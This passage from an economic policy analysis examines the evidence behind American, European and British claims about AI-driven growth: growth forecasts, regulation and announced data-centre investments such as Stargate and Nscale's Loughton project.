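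This inference doesn't hold. National accounts count a data centre as output when a company builds it, whether or not it later makes anybody more productive, but Acemoglu and Arnon were estimating what the economy gains over ten years as firms use AI. The Council acknowledges in a footnote that the 1.3% comes before any gains in productivity, but it does not withdraw the conclusion. Half a year at an annualised 1.3% also adds only about 0.65% to output, which is less than Acemoglu's lowest figure. The boom could still be evidence against the low estimates if companies keep investing on this scale, because capital deepening may then be much greater than modellers expected, and the simple task-based formula leaves it out altogether. That would take years to show, and it depends on the data centres earning back their cost.

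Because forecasts differ so much, the Council prefers to track investment, AI model performance and adoption, which it can measure now. It considers total factor productivity (TFP) the most important measure for growth, but one that responds late. It points out that much of the productivity gain of the 1990s came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. This history is a good reason for patience, but it also makes the optimistic view hard to refute for now, because a large delayed effect and a small effect look alike in the early data.

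Even adoption is hard to measure. The Council reports that 78% of organisations used AI in 2024, that 45% of businesses pay for an AI subscription, and that about 10% of firms used AI to produce goods and services in September 2025. These figures come from surveys that asked different questions. A task-based model multiplies its other terms by the adoption rate, so using 78% instead of 10% would raise the result almost eightfold.

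The Council's comparison of growth rates is weaker evidence still. Members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% a year between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.1% in the G7. The Council finds this "not surprising" and credits the members' forward-looking view of technology. But one member, Qatar, is a gas exporter that signed only in January 2026.

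### Forecasts for policy, none for harm

The Council does make its own forecasts for the administration's programme. It expects the tax law of July 2025 to raise growth by more than 1% a year for four years, and energy policy to make the economy 0.3% to 1.2% larger by 2035. It estimates that deregulation could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades, or 6% to 17% in total by 2045.

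This last estimate comes from a Council study of June 2025 on the administration's deregulation across the whole economy. The Council does not say how much of the gain would come from rules that affect AI, so the estimate does not fill the Action Plan's gap on the effect of AI policy. If the figures are right, deregulation would add more to American growth than AI does in Arnon's projection, where AI's contribution peaks at about 0.2 percentage points a year. The Council cites seven studies of the harm regulation does through higher prices, weaker competition, fewer start-ups and more poverty. It subtracts nothing for the accidents or pollution that the repealed rules might have prevented.

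The survey also does not estimate the harm that AI could do. The economists discuss jobs at some length. They cite falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as programming, as well as studies that find no such effect, and argue that earlier technologies eventually created more work. They accept that some AI investments will lose money, but they put no cost on cyberattacks, accidents or weapons. Six months earlier, the White House had warned in the Action Plan that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and had conceded that the inner workings of such systems are "poorly understood".

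The Council says artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks humans can, is "generally outside the scope" of its analysis. That limit is reasonable for a short paper, but the Council also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build AGI or something beyond it, so part of the investment it counts as evidence of growth pays for a technology whose effects it leaves aside. In January 2026 the Council could still describe AI agents as unable to carry out substantive projects by themselves. By November METR, the evaluator whose data the Council had used, reported that public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

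### What the Industrial Revolution comparison supports

Historians use "Great Divergence" for the period in which Western Europe, led by Britain, pulled far ahead of China, India and most of the world in income per person. The Council takes the term from a 2000 book by the historian Kenneth Pomeranz and says that economies had grown at similarly slow rates for centuries before the industrialising ones accelerated. It asks whether there will be a second divergence if AI proves as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. The paper doesn't examine how likely AI is to be that transformative.

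Growth during the original Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. Economic historians generally estimate that British output per person grew by about half a per cent a year or less between 1760 and 1830. Steam power, Vance's example, took even longer to have much effect on growth. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that it added no more than a few hundredths of a percentage point a year to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, more than 80 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769.

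Growth of half a per cent a year comes to about 5% after ten years, and steam's contribution at its peak to about 4%. Both would fall within the estimates that the Council calls mid-range. So if AI's first decade resembled the Industrial Revolution, the gains would be moderate, and if AI resembled steam in particular, they would also come late. The Industrial Revolution changed the world because growth continued for two centuries, which a ten-year estimate cannot capture. AI could well move faster, because software spreads more easily than steam engines, companies already own the computers and networks to run it, and AI may speed up research. But these are differences between AI and steam, so the historical comparison does not support expecting rapid gains.

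The Council offers a closer precedent, calculating from a think tank's 2010 study that information technology had made the American economy about 14% larger. Goldman Sachs's estimate for AI, 7% after ten years, is half that gain, while Aldasoro's estimates are considerably higher than 14%.

The Council also compares the scale of the AI boom to that of railway investment, which rose from 0.9% of American GDP in 1839 to a peak of 2.6% in 1854. This comparison may understate its case. The railway figures are shares of GDP, while the 1.3% for AI is the rate at which investment was adding to GDP. On the same basis, railway investment rose by about a tenth of a percentage point of GDP a year over those fifteen years, while AI investment rose by more than half a point in six months. The AI boom was therefore much steeper, though this comparison covers only spending.

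History does not particularly support deregulation either. Pomeranz argued that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, and that Britain then benefited from conveniently located coal and from land and raw materials in the Americas. Other historians give more credit to British institutions, or to high wages that made labour-saving machines worth buying. The Council discusses none of these explanations, although it presents deregulation as part of the groundwork for American dominance in AI.

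The White House economists' paper includes mixed evidence on whether AI will widen the gaps between countries. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. The United States also has about 74% of the world's computing capacity for AI, according to a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the total. Yet the best models from seven countries are within 11 months of one another. Middle-income economies accounted for half of all use of generative AI in 2024, while low-income ones accounted for less than 1%. These figures suggest that the poorest countries could fall further behind, but they are weaker evidence that America will pull away from countries that can buy or copy its technology.

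The survey includes a study of this question, by Alonso and colleagues. By the Council's account, if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers, the divergence occurs and the American gain approaches the top of the study's 4.7% to 19.5% range. The Action Plan had told American workers not to expect such replacement.

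## Growth and investment figures in the EU's competitiveness documents

The EU based its case for faster AI adoption on weak productivity and, like America's AI Action Plan, started without a forecast of what AI would add to growth. The Draghi report found that the gap between American and European output had widened from slightly more than 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023 at constant prices. Adjusted for price differences between the two economies, the gap was only 12%, and a footnote warned that the value for any given year is "only indicative". Measuring output per person accounts for America's faster population growth. On that measure, with the same price adjustment, the gap rose from 31% to 34%, and the report attributed around 70% of it to lower productivity in the EU.

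### Technology's part in the gap

European labour productivity rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, and has since fallen below 80%. Draghi's main evidence that technology explains this reversal is a breakdown of productivity growth by industry between 2000 and 2019. Outside computer manufacturing and the information and communication industries, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the United States and 0.6% in the ten EU countries with suitable data. He considered the true difference close to zero, because productivity grew slightly faster in the EU as a whole than in those ten countries.

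The breakdown is an accounting exercise, so it shows which industries the gap appears in, but not that a larger technology sector would have closed it. Draghi also thought it might understate technology's importance, because it counts productivity growth at American banks and professional firms under finance and professional services, even though part of that growth came from using digital tools well.

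*Rewiring Europe* (2026), from the Productivity Institute in Britain, gives more weight to Europe's failure to spread technology through older industries. It finds that slow growth is widespread within Europe's industries and has less to do with its mix of industries. This matters for AI policy because Europe needs computing power and venture capital if it mainly lacks technology companies, but skills and better management if ordinary firms are slow to adopt new technology. In the second case, American AI might serve almost as well as European. Draghi wanted action on both problems, and noted that 30% of large EU businesses used AI in 2023 but only 7% of small and medium-sized ones.

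Much of what Europeans describe as falling behind in technology is an old productivity gap combined with a more recent gap in the growth of hours worked. Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU* (2024), which Google commissioned, puts hourly productivity growth from 1995 to 2010 at 2.3% a year in the United States and 1.1% in eleven euro-area countries. From 2010 to 2022 it was 1.1% a year in both. American output still grew 0.9 percentage points a year faster after 2010, but almost all of the difference came from hours worked, which rose by 1.1% a year in the United States and 0.3% in the EU. American productivity has, however, pulled ahead again since the pandemic.

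### Where the €750–800 billion comes from

Draghi's best-known figure is the cost of meeting the goals in his report, which would require the EU to invest at least an additional €750 billion to €800 billion a year, or 4.4% to 4.7% of its 2023 output. Total investment would have to rise from about 22% of output to 27%. By comparison, the Marshall Plan gave recipient countries 1% to 2% of output a year.

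The figure comes from Commission estimates of what each goal would cost beyond current investment. The energy transition accounts for €450 billion, digital technology for €150 billion, breakthrough innovation for €100 billion to €150 billion and defence for €50 billion. AI is not listed separately. The defence amount comes from the Commission's June 2024 estimate that Europe needed an extra €500 billion over a decade. Because the total is the sum of the costs of separate policy targets, rather than an estimate of the investment needed to close the productivity gap, it changes whenever a target does. For example, NATO's members agreed in June 2025 to aim for defence spending of 5% of output, which already makes €50 billion look too low.

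Draghi based his estimate of the effect on growth on simulations by the Commission and the IMF. In these simulations, if the EU invested an extra 5% of output every year, output would be around 6% higher within 15 years, or about 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. That is a small return on so much money, although cleaner energy and stronger defence have benefits that output doesn't measure. Private investors would have to supply about four fifths of the total. In the Commission's model, they would do this without government support only if the cost of capital fell by about 2.5 percentage points, which Draghi thought unlikely. He concluded that governments would have to subsidise private investment as well as invest themselves.

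Draghi added that a 2% rise in the level of total factor productivity (TFP) within ten years could cover up to a third of the public cost. He offered this as an example, not a forecast of what AI or reform would achieve, and called it modest beside a 20% gap in TFP between the EU and the United States. The Centre for European Reform (2024), a think tank, thought he had set policymakers the right challenge but noted that member states had so far been reluctant to give Brussels more power in areas such as defence.

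### The AI estimates that Draghi cited

Draghi described estimates of AI's effect on total productivity as "still uncertain" and gave none. His endnote cites Acemoglu's 2024 paper as an example, and its forecast is one of the lowest in the field. He still saw "clear signs" that AI would revolutionise several industries in which Europe specialises, and he gave monetary figures for two of them.

For drugs and medical devices, Draghi cited gains of $60 billion to $110 billion a year. The McKinsey Global Institute had published the same range for the industry worldwide, so only part of it would go to Europe. For energy, he cited a market of up to $13 billion for future AI applications. The International Energy Agency had quoted that figure in 2023, along with the count of more than 50 uses that also appears in his text. Market size measures what customers spend on AI tools and is a poor guide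 to how much the tools save them, which could be several times more or nothing.

His figures on jobs come from the United States, where researchers, several of them at OpenAI, estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of around 80% of workers, and at least half the tasks of almost 20%. These figures measure exposure, the first factor in the task-based formula. Estimating a gain in output also requires figures for adoption and savings.

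Draghi's argument for AI is therefore mostly qualitative. He draws a reasonable lesson from history, that Europe should not miss a second digital revolution, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on AI or which protections would be worth giving up for it.

### From the Compass to the Digital Omnibus

Draghi's recommendations reached policy quickly. According to the European Commission, many of them went into von der Leyen's programme for her second term and her instructions to individual commissioners. The Commission's *Competitiveness Compass for the EU* (2025) warned that without higher productivity Europe "risks to be stuck on a low-growth path", with lower incomes and less welfare. It also repeated the €750–800 billion figure, citing Draghi.

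The Compass also aimed to simplify EU law enough to cut companies' administrative costs by at least 25%, or 35% for small and medium-sized companies. The Commission valued the general target at €37.5 billion a year, a quarter of the €150 billion that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had estimated for recurring administrative costs in 2022. The target was a political goal covering every field of law, so officials chose the percentage before they knew which rules would change. Meeting it would save companies the equivalent of about 0.2% of EU output a year.

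In the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the European Commission described AI as pivotal for growth but forecast neither output nor productivity. The largest economic benefit in the plan concerns translation. The Commission thought better language data might add up to €360 billion to trade within the EU by helping companies sell across language borders. A footnote attributes the figure to a language technology study that the Commission's digital department commissioned. An increase in trade between member states does not necessarily increase Europe's output. If a Spanish firm buys a German machine instead of a Spanish one, trade within the EU rises, but total output may not.

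The plan's other numbers describe current conditions or planned investment. Only 13.5% of EU companies had adopted AI in 2024, according to Eurostat. The EU's agency for vocational training found that 61% of adult workers would need new skills because of AI and that 15% had received any training in it. The €200 billion InvestAI total is planned investment. The Commission also promised a help desk, guidance and templates for companies that have to comply with the AI Act, but did not estimate what these would save.

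The Apply AI Strategy followed on 8 October 2025. It asks companies and public bodies to consider AI first when they look for solutions, and promotes AI in sectors such as health care, energy and manufacturing. The roughly €1 billion that the Commission publicised with the strategy is funding from existing EU programmes.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission shifted its emphasis to savings when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's laws on data, privacy, cybersecurity and AI. The package would delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The Commission expected it to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. One of the AI measures, which extends concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones, would save at least €225 million a year. Both amounts come from the Commission's own analysis of compliance costs.

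Spread over three years, €5 billion comes to less than €2 billion a year, or about 0.01% of EU output. The Commission also said that European Business Wallets, a proposed digital identity with which companies could sign and exchange official documents, might save businesses another €150 billion a year. That equals the entire administrative cost on which officials had based the 25% target ten months earlier. Both amounts could be right if the wallets also save money in dealings between companies, but then the projected saving would not measure the cost of EU rules. The projected saving also depends on very wide use of a product that did not yet exist.

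### Google's 8%

Europe does have a headline figure for AI and growth, but it came from a company. Implement Consulting Group, a Danish consultancy, estimated for Google that generative AI could add €1.2 trillion to €1.4 trillion to the EU's output in ten years, or 8%. Its method has four steps:

1. Implement took 39 kinds of work activity from O*NET, an American database of occupations, and estimated how much of each generative AI could do. It assumed that AI could do nothing above level 4 on the database's seven-point scale of difficulty.
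2. It combined these estimates for about 900 American occupations and matched the results to European jobs. On this basis AI would assist people in 61% of jobs and leave 32% largely unchanged. In the other 7%, AI would take over so much of the work that people might need to move to new jobs.
3. It assigned a productivity gain to the workers whom AI assists and assumed that displaced workers find slightly less productive jobs. It then weighted the gains by the size of each industry.
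4. It applied an S-shaped adoption curve, on which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Half of the possible adoption happens by the mid-2030s, and the rest takes 20 to 25 years from the start.

Workers assisted by AI contribute €1.0 trillion to €1.1 trillion of the result. Displaced workers who move to other jobs add €300 billion to €350 billion, from which up to €100 billion is subtracted because their new jobs are less productive. Total employment is assumed to stay the same.

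Implement took this method from Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs. IMF staff had also used the pair's 2023 research to set the strength of their own productivity channel. Because the estimates of 1.5 points a year for Britain and 8% for Europe both draw on Briggs and Kodnani's work, neither is independent evidence for the other.

The 8% is a gain in the level of output, equal to about 0.8 points of extra growth a year over the decade. Implement also gives a rate of 1.4 points, but only for the peak year. Its closing chapter describes an economy with "a permanently higher growth rate", but nothing in the four steps would produce that, because the model has no further source of growth once firms have finished adopting the technology.

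Those who cite the 8% figure rarely mention several conditions in the notes. Implement warns that the 8% may not be fully additional to ordinary growth forecasts, which already allow for some new technology. It calls the figure a gross contribution, of which only a share would be a net gain. The estimate could also be too low, because the study covers only generative AI and its limit on difficulty reflects what AI could do in 2023.

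The Implement scenario most useful to opponents of regulation is a five-year delay in adoption, which cuts the gain from 8% to 2%. The drop looks dramatic because Implement measures the gain after ten years, close to the steepest part of the curve, when a country five years behind is still on the flat part. That country would reach the same 8% five years later, so the loss would be real but temporary. Implement does not show that any law would cause such a delay. Its example is Meta's decision in 2024 to postpone the launch of an AI model in the EU, and Meta's AI assistant arrived there within a year.

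The study also gives little support to the argument that AI will restore Europe's position. Implement expects the United States to gain 9% from AI, slightly more than the EU, while Europe's working-age population shrinks by 7%. In its main scenario, the American economy goes from 16% larger than the EU's to 23% larger by 2034. Even if AI proves more powerful and raises European output by 10%, the gap widens to 21%.

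Draghi cannot have relied on the published study, because the article that presented it, Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of generative AI in the EU* (2024), is dated 30 September, three weeks after his report. Implement drew on his report instead, framing its results as an answer to the problem he had described. The Commission did not use the 8% figure in the AI Continent Action Plan either.

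In *AI can boost growth and make Europe more competitive*, Brittin, Google's president for Europe at the time, presented the 8% figure and then turned to Draghi's account of Europe's decline. A hurried reader could easily take the two for one official argument. According to the study's disclaimer, Google does not endorse any of the estimates. Implement Consulting Group's follow-up, *The European AI innovation opportunity* (2025), opens with Draghi's case for raising productivity through innovation.

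### The IMF's 1%

An IMF team published a much lower estimate for Europe while the Commission was preparing its plans. In *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity*, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) expected AI to raise European productivity by around 1% in total over five years. They found that the gain varies widely between countries and scenarios and is substantially larger in richer countries. They called the gain modest, though it is larger than Acemoglu's estimate for the United States.

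The table compares it with Implement's scenarios and with the simulated investment programme in Draghi's report. The last column shows each gain spread evenly over its period.

| Estimate for Europe | Gain in level | Period | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misch and colleagues | about 1% (productivity) | 5 years | 0.2 points |
| Implement, five-year delay | 2% (output) | 10 years | 0.2 points |
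| Implement, displaced workers not re-employed | 5% (output) | 10 years | 0.5 points |
| Implement, main scenario | 8% (output) | 10 years | 0.8 points |
| Implement, more powerful AI | 10% (output) | 10 years | 1.0 points |
| Commission and IMF simulations, extra investment of 5% of output a year | about 6% (output) | 15 years | 0.4 points |

The IMF team's central estimate implies growth about as fast as in Implement's delayed scenario. Part of the difference from Implement's faster scenario arises because the IMF team's estimate covers five years, which would capture only the slow start of an adoption curve like Implement's. The rest depends mainly on how many tasks AI affects, how much it saves on each and how many firms use it. The closest the Commission comes to its own growth estimate in these documents is the simulated investment programme, which covers investment of all kinds, not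 just AI.

The Commission gave no forecast of the economic gain from AI, although it could have used the IMF's recent, public estimate for Europe. That estimate, a gain of 1% over five years, would have done little to promote a plan to make Europe "a leading AI continent". By leaving out a forecast, the Commission avoided the British government's mistake of promoting the top of a range, but it also left the public unable to tell whether the expected benefit was closer to 1% or to 8%.

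### The evidence that regulation holds back growth

Draghi's evidence on regulation is mostly counts and examples. He cited around 100 EU technology laws and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. He also compared about 13,000 acts that the EU passed between 2019 and 2024 with about 3,500 US federal laws and 2,000 federal resolutions. He acknowledged that different legal systems make the comparison difficult. It is weaker than it looks because the EU total includes thousands of technical measures that the Commission uses to put laws into effect, while the US total leaves out state laws and the roughly 3,000 rules that federal agencies issue each year.

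On AI, he objected that the AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which some leading models had already exceeded. He argued that large companies, often foreign ones, can afford to comply with such rules while young European ones cannot. This is plausible, since the same legal fees take up a larger share of the budget at a firm with ten employees. But he did not estimate how much growth Europe loses as a result, and he said the EU has no quantitative framework for weighing the costs and benefits of new laws.

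In a European Investment Bank survey, more than 60% of EU companies called regulation an obstacle to investment. In a poll that Implement cites, 44% of small and medium-sized firms named worries about present or future regulation as a barrier to using AI. The cost of the tools, a lack of skills and security were each named by 46%. Regulation is thus one of several similarly common obstacles in that poll, and repealing rules would not address the others. Some of the worry about regulation is about uncertainty, which clearer rules might reduce.

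Draghi later offered firmer evidence on privacy law. In a September 2025 speech, he cited research finding that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had raised the cost of data by about 20% for European firms compared with American ones. The study compared how much data customers of a large cloud provider stored and processed before and after the law took effect. It measured the effect of an actual rule, but on one input and not on growth. In the same speech, Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

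Among these sources, only Misch and colleagues estimate how European regulation affects the total gain from AI. They calculated that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could together reduce Europe's productivity gain by over 30%. On a gain of 1%, that is about 0.3% of output after five years, or roughly €50 billion a year. The result depends on their assumption that exposure to AI is 50% lower wherever the rules apply. It also combines the AI Act with much older national rules, such as those on who may practise medicine or law, so AI safety rules alone would account for less. Still, €50 billion is far more than the €5 billion in paperwork costs that the Digital Omnibus would save. If the rules do deter firms from using AI, supporters of deregulation can fairly reply to critics of the Omnibus that its main benefit would be faster adoption.

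Critics of this account point to other causes. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in 2024 that Europe's lack of large technology companies has less to do with digital regulation than with its fragmented market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent. Draghi lists several of the same problems, so he and Bradford disagree mainly about how much digital rules matter. Bergeaud (2024), in a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, blamed an inadequate innovation policy going back to the 1970s and feared that AI would again leave Europe a "second mover".

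The dates support the critics on how the productivity gap arose. Most of it opened between 1995 and 2010. The GDPR took effect in 2018, and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a month before Draghi's report, with most of its duties still to come. Neither law can have caused most of the gap, although both could make it harder to close.

Draghi's largest estimate of the cost of barriers inside Europe, which he cited from a different source, is that the remaining obstacles to trade between member states cost the EU around 10% of its potential output. That is more than Implement expects from generative AI in a decade. If the estimate is even roughly right, replacing 27 sets of national rules with one would do more for growth than removing rules on AI. The Commission makes the same argument for the AI Act, which it presents as a way to stop member states from each passing their own AI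 rules.

Other critics object to what the Commission left out of its calculation. In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions called the planned Omnibus the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The Commission had prepared a staff paper on costs and savings instead of a full impact assessment, the study that normally accompanies a major proposal and compares it with alternatives. Officials could therefore estimate how much companies would save on paperwork, but not the cost of any harm that might result from delaying the high-risk rules by 16 months.

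## Announced investment totals and what was built

Besides growth figures, all three governments publicised large sums that companies intended to spend on AI. Most of these companies could drop their announced plans without penalty, although the totals sound firmer than a forecast because the companies are named.

| Total | Who pledged it | Period | How much was new | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
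| UK, £25 billion | Blackstone, Amazon and others | five years for Amazon's part | none in January 2025, when officials cited it again | none stated |
| UK, £14 billion | Vantage, Nscale, Kyndryl | three years for Nscale and Kyndryl, open for Vantage | presented as all new | none stated |
| Stargate, $500 billion | SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle, MGX | four years | most, but one site was already under construction | none |
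| InvestAI, €200 billion | companies and investors €150 billion, EU €50 billion | five years for the private part | the EU part draws on existing programmes | at most €50 billion |

### Who pledged the money

In a press release on 13 January 2025, the UK government announced that three companies had "committed" £14 billion and 13,250 jobs, but it described the individual investments in weaker terms. Vantage, which builds data centres, "plans to invest" over £12 billion, about six sevenths of the total, with no end date. Kyndryl, an IT services company, planned up to 1,000 jobs in Liverpool but named no sum. Nscale, a young British company that rents out computing power for AI, would invest $2.5 billion (about £2 billion) over three years. Nscale (2025) also called this investment a plan. The trade site DatacenterDynamics reported it as £2.5 billion, apparently confusing pounds with dollars,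 which overstated it by more than a fifth.

In the same release, officials described the earlier £25 billion both as AI investment announced at the International Investment Summit of October 2024 and as data-centre investment announced since Labour took office that July. The second description fits better, because the government counted only £6.3 billion for data centres at the summit. Most of the rest came from September announcements by the investment firm Blackstone (£10 billion) and Amazon's cloud division (£8 billion).

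By June 2025 the total had reached £45 billion. The minister Patrick Vallance told Parliament that the AI Growth Zones, planning and power reforms, and the classification of data centres as critical infrastructure had "already resulted in" this investment (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025, reproduces the official answer). But companies had announced £25 billion of it before the government named its first growth zone in January 2025, so Vallance was crediting government policy with spending that some of them had planned without it. Public funding for the Action Plan was much smaller, at just over £2 billion, about half of it for public computing, according to another of his answers that month, also on Parallel Parliament.

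At least one later total came from the government rather than from investors. In September 2025 the government said that a growth zone in the North East would attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that a freedom of information request has since shown this figure to be the technology department's estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission when the government created the zone. The research behind this finding is *Zoned Out*, by Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group that wants a pause on new zones. EuropeanPowell, a blogger, advised on that research, so neither is neutral, but the description of the £20 billion comes from the department itself.

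Stargate is a private venture that Donald Trump presented at the White House on 21 January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. These companies and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, were to supply the first equity. They said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would start investing $100 billion of it immediately. Trump offered emergency powers to speed up the electricity supply, but no federal money. Elon Musk, a rival of OpenAI, said the backers did not have the funds, which OpenAI's Sam Altman denied. The first site, in Abilene, Texas, had been under construction since 2024.

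Eight months later Abilene was partly running, and the partners had named sites that would need more than $400 billion over three years, though most of that money had not yet been spent. Much of it depends on OpenAI, which had reportedly agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, at a time when its revenue was around $13 billion a year.

Von der Leyen announced InvestAI in Paris on 11 February 2025. She welcomed a €150 billion pledge from a group of companies and investors and said the EU would "top up" the amount by €50 billion. The Commission reserved €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and planned to take the initial EU funding from existing programmes. Its first invitation to potential gigafactory bidders drew 76 non-binding expressions of interest, and the formal call for bids slipped from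 late 2025 into 2026. Even if all €200 billion arrived within five years, it would come to €40 billion a year, about a twentieth of the additional annual investment Draghi had called for.

### The data centre at Loughton

Of the three companies behind the £14 billion, Nscale has the fullest public record, because it has applied to list its shares in New York and members of Parliament have asked about it. In January 2025 the government said Nscale had signed a contract to build Britain's largest "sovereign" AI data centre in Loughton, Essex, by 2026.

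In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in a parliamentary question whether a formal contract for the construction existed. He replied that this was "for the lead private sector investor to confirm", according to Parallel Parliament's *Nscale* (2026). The site also records him giving the same answer when asked what checks the department had made before it announced the $2.5 billion. The government was declining to confirm a contract it had announced fourteen months earlier, though commercial confidentiality is a normal reason for such a reply.

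The project gained a major customer in September 2025, when Microsoft said it would spend $30 billion in Britain by 2028, partly on a supercomputer at Loughton with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* still gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the opening date. But according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026), Nscale planned to deliver the chips only in the first quarter of 2027, so a fully working supercomputer in 2026 was already unlikely.

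In July, Pratty (2026), in *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays*, reported that the Loughton site's 90-megawatt grid connection would not be ready for a 2027 opening and that Nscale was talking to Bloom Energy, an American fuel-cell maker. By October, the connection date had moved to the 2030s and Microsoft, the only customer Nscale had announced for the site, had left the project, according to BBC and Telegraph reports cited by Ingham (2026) in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*. Nscale attributes the delay to a London-wide grid problem and says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power. Its work with Microsoft in Norway, Portugal and the United States continues.

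The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on* notes that Nscale had planning permission and an agreed grid connection, so planning permission was not the obstacle. Loughton Town Council (2026) recorded in July that the district council had given outline permission for a data centre in the town, despite a petition with over 2,000 signatures. The application's reference number dates it to 2022. If the application is for Nscale's site, as seems likely, somebody was trying to build a data centre there more than two years before the government presented it as a result of the Action Plan.

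The queue for grid connections shows the gap between announced and finished projects. Ingham cites figures from the energy regulator Ofgem showing that contracted offers for new demand on the grid rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025. Data centres made up at least 80 of the 125 gigawatts. A UK Parliament committee heard that the country's existing data centres have a capacity of around 1.6 gigawatts, so developers have reserved about fifty times that amount.

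Many of these projects will never be built, which is why Ofgem has proposed a commitment fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt. Developers would get it back when the site receives power and lose it if they leave the queue early. For 90 megawatts the fee would be £21 million to £64 million, or 1% to 3% of Loughton's £2 billion, which is small for a serious investor but more than a company risks by announcing a project.

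Some pledges have produced working equipment. CoreWeave, an American provider of computing power, promised Britain £2.5 billion in two stages. Asked how many new data centres CoreWeave's money had built, Narayan said the first £1 billion covered a European headquarters, jobs and AI computing equipment in two data centres, according to Parallel Parliament's *CoreWeave* (2026). In another answer on Parallel Parliament, he said the government does not publish how companies divide such investments between construction, equipment and leases. Equipment can be just as useful in an existing building as in a new one, but without that breakdown the public can't add up what the pledges have built or tell how much of the money went abroad to pay for chips.

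### Investment as a cost

Even if Loughton had opened on time, the £2 billion would still have been a cost. When British officials appraise a public project under the Treasury's rules, they count construction spending as a cost and must show separately what people will gain. A company likewise spends money now because it expects customers to pay it more than that later, and that expectation can be wrong.

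Suppose a data centre costs £2 billion, half for the building and its power supply, which last 20 years, and half for chips, which last five. It loses £250 million of its value every year (£50 million on the building and power supply and £200 million on the chips). Customers have to pay enough to cover that loss as well as electricity, staff and interest. The chips keep losing value even if they sit idle because there isn't enough power to run them.

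Nscale's spending has run far ahead of its income. In the first half of 2026 it lost about $1 billion on revenue of $140.6 million. Its customer agreements are worth $103.4 billion over their full terms, but according to EconoTimes only $2.6 billion of this, or 2.5%, was active at the end of August. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a $44.6 billion project for Anthropic still lacks financing. The losses don't prove that the business will fail, since a growing company can lose money for years and then do well, but most of the income meant to justify the investment is still to come.

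Investment is some evidence of future gains. Companies that risk their own money have usually studied the market more closely than a minister has, and when many of them invest at once, they evidently expect strong demand. Their expectations have been wrong before, though. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than anyone needed at the time, and several went bankrupt. The cable later carried cheap internet traffic, so the public gained from investments that lost money for the investors. We can't tell from a total such as £14 billion whether investors, customers, both or neither will gain. Adding this total to the £47 billion a year that the government expected from AI would be double counting, because the investment is part of the cost of achieving those gains.

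### How data-centre spending enters GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a given period. Statisticians commonly calculate it from spending:

*GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports*

Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because spending by households, companies and the state includes goods and services produced abroad. Without the subtraction, a server made in Taiwan would count as American output.

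Suppose an American data centre costs $10 billion, of which $4 billion goes to American firms for the building, the cooling and some of the equipment, and $6 billion goes on imported servers. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. The imports are subtracted because investment already includes them, not because buying the servers damaged the economy. Britain does not manufacture the chips used in such servers, so nearly everything a company there spends on them cancels out in the same way.

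Chips designed by an American company and made in Taiwan complicate the calculation. The designer's profit is American income and in principle counts toward American GDP through exports or trading margins, but statisticians find it hard to record accurately. Timing is also a problem, because American companies rushed to import goods in early 2025 before new tariffs took effect, and some of the equipment arrived months before anyone installed it.

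GDP is also "gross", meaning it doesn't subtract the wear on existing equipment. A billion dollars of domestically produced equipment that is obsolete in five years adds as much to GDP in the year of purchase as a billion-dollar bridge that lasts a century. In later years, the equipment adds to output only while it works and has customers.

### The claim of 1.3 points

Whether imports are subtracted matters for the Council of Economic Advisers' claim that AI-related investment raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. Where it gives this figure, the Council does not cite a source or say whether it subtracted imports. A calculation that does not subtract them produces a very similar result.

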